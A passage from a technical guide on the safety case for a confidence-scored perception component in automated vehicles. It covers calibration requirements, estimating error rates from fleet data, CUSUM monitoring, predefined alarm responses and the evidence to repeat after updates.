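The weakest assumption is that the test stretches are typical of operation. The binomial test relies on this without checking it, and more samples from the same roads would not support it. The developer can defend the assumption with records of where and when the fleet drives, but can confirm it only in operation.

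ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example of such an argument in an annex, and has clauses on evaluating the argument and re-evaluating it during operation. The assumptions column is a good place to start the re-evaluation, because each entry is something that can stop being true after approval.

### The case for leaving calibration out

Some engineers would leave calibration out of specifications. Bloomfield and colleagues, for example, would specify error rates and let the developer choose the threshold. That would suit the path requirement if a single gate used the score, but not if several programs used it or if the planner's threshold changed with the situation.

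Calibration needs to be tested on the component because road tests produce far too few serious failures to show whether the confidence score can be trusted, while a component test can produce hundreds of difficult cases in a week. A related objection is that only the vehicle's behaviour matters, and that a component requirement encourages the supplier to improve a figure that has no effect on the road. To guard against this, the calibration requirement should be removed if nobody can name the software that uses the score and the hazard that results when the score is wrong.

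People also learn to satisfy a metric without improving what it is meant to measure. The EDA annex takes its reliability metrics from *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, an article by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. Oksuz and colleagues showed how easily this happens by adding one-pixel dummy boxes that lowered a detector's calibration error without improving the detector. A limit on errors counted above the thresholds in use is harder to game than a limit on an average such as ECE, and the requirements for accuracy and availability rule out the easiest tricks.

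A project can still set a calibration figure for one component, although some people consider any figure premature and can cite ISO's statement that detailed requirements are not yet possible. That statement concerns a specification for every vehicle and every use of AI. ISO's emphasis on project-specific arguments, if anything, encourages a project to set its own figure.

The hardest objection to answer is that calibration may not hold when conditions change, so a calibration figure in a specification creates false confidence. Listing the changed conditions under which calibration must hold helps only if the developer can test them or the vehicle can detect that it has left them. If neither is possible, the safety argument shouldn't rely on the confidence score at all.

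### Getting labels from the road

EASA's concept paper distinguishes three uses of recorded data: the operator checks that it is using the system safely, the developer looks for deviations from expected behaviour and for drift in the inputs, and investigators reconstruct accidents. For the first two uses, the records should be enough to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs that led to it.

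A count of confident errors is not quite enough to check calibration. Fifty confident errors could mean an error rate of 5% or 0.05%, depending on how many confident outputs there were. The vehicle therefore has to count all its outputs by score and slice, and keep a random sample of the ordinary ones. Each record should contain the score before and after recalibration, the software version, the conditions and what the planner did.

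Many labels become available shortly after the output, without manual labelling. If the component reports "clear" and the vehicle then drives the 60 metres without meeting anything, the output was probably right. The planner normally drives on after a confident "clear", so these delayed labels are most plentiful in the high-confidence band, which is the one that matters. Some will be wrong, because a dog may leave the road before the vehicle arrives, or a cyclist may enter it after the component gives its output. If the radar triggers the brakes, someone has to check whether there was an obstacle.

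Disagreement between sensors helps to find errors, but it doesn't give the error rate directly. Suppose a fleet records 200,000 confident "clear" outputs in a month and the radar contradicts 1,000 of them. Reviewers label a random sample from each group:

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar disagrees | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Radar agrees | 199,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 398 |

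The estimated error rate is 998 in 200,000, or about 0.5%. Checking only the disagreements would have given 0.3% and missed every obstacle that both sensors overlooked. The estimate for the second group is rough because it depends on four errors, so most of any extra labelling should go there.

Some signals need no labels, such as the rate of disagreement, the share of outputs in each score band and, for a tracker, the NIS. They are easy enough to compute every day. They can reveal a change, but not whether the scores are still right, and they can stay steady while accuracy falls.

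### Testing again and again

Daily tests accumulate false alarms just as tests of many slices do. Sequential tests avoid this by controlling false alarms over the whole period. A common one is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total S that rises with each error, falls slightly with each correct output and never goes below zero:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + step)

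The steps depend on the error rate in normal operation and on the rate that the developer wants to detect. For 0.5% and 2%, they are

- wrong output: ln(0.02 / 0.005) = +1.39
- correct output: ln(0.98 / 0.995) = −0.015

An alarm limit of 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000, keeps false alarms at least 100,000 labelled outputs apart on average, as long as the error rate stays at 0.5% and the outputs are independent. At 300 labels a day, that is at most about one false alarm every 11 months. If the error rate jumps to 2%, S rises by about 0.013 per output and reaches the limit after about 900 outputs, or three days.

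Spreading the same 300 labels over ten slices leaves the overall number of false alarms unchanged, but a fault in one slice then takes about a month to detect. Dangerous slices should therefore get more than their share of the labels. This test is also slow to detect an error rate just above the 1% limit, because it is designed to detect a rate of 2%. The developer should repeat the full binomial test on fresh data at fixed intervals, such as once a year.

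### Deciding in advance what an alarm triggers

UL 4600 uses the term safety performance indicator for a measurement that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. An indicator is of little use if people start to argue about its meaning only after it has changed, so the developer should fix the response before the first vehicle enters service:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The share of outputs scored 0.99 or more leaves the range seen in testing | Label an extra sample from the affected slice |
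| The radar contradicts the component twice as often as in testing | Inspect both sensors and label the contradictions |
| The CUSUM reaches its limit in a slice | Stop relying on the score there, and reduce speed or use another sensor until someone finds the cause |
| A confident "clear" precedes a collision or near miss | Preserve the data and investigate at once, whatever the statistics |
| New labels show an error rate above 1% | Withdraw the claim and repeat the tests after the repair |

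Someone also needs the authority to restrict the fleet without first having to justify the cost. For systems with a human user, EASA's concept paper adds that training and instructions should include procedures for handling the confidence monitor's output, and that users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

### Repeating the evidence after an update

The test results apply to one combination of network, camera, correction and threshold. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA's proposal would prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation, which at least keeps the tested network fixed between releases. Planned updates still require new evidence, though not always all of it:

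| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | New correction and threshold, then every test, on data that played no part in the retraining |
| Different processor or numerical precision | Replay of the test images, comparing scores, ranking and errors in the band |
| New camera, lens or mounting position | New recordings in every slice, alongside the old camera if possible |
| New correction function | The band tests, because different outputs now score 0.99 or more |
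| Lower threshold in the planner | A test of the outputs that the planner now accepts |
| New region or season | New slices, or evidence that the existing ones cover it |

A change of threshold is the easiest to overlook, because the component stays the same and its supplier may never hear of it. Suppose the planner's developers lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.98 to reduce needless slowdowns. In the slice that passed with four errors in 1,000, this admits another 200 outputs, six of them wrong, which brings the total to ten errors in 1,200. The observed error rate of 0.83% still looks acceptable, but the upper limit is 1.4%, so the slice no longer meets the requirement. The newly accepted outputs are wrong 3% of the time, although their scores imply at most 2%.
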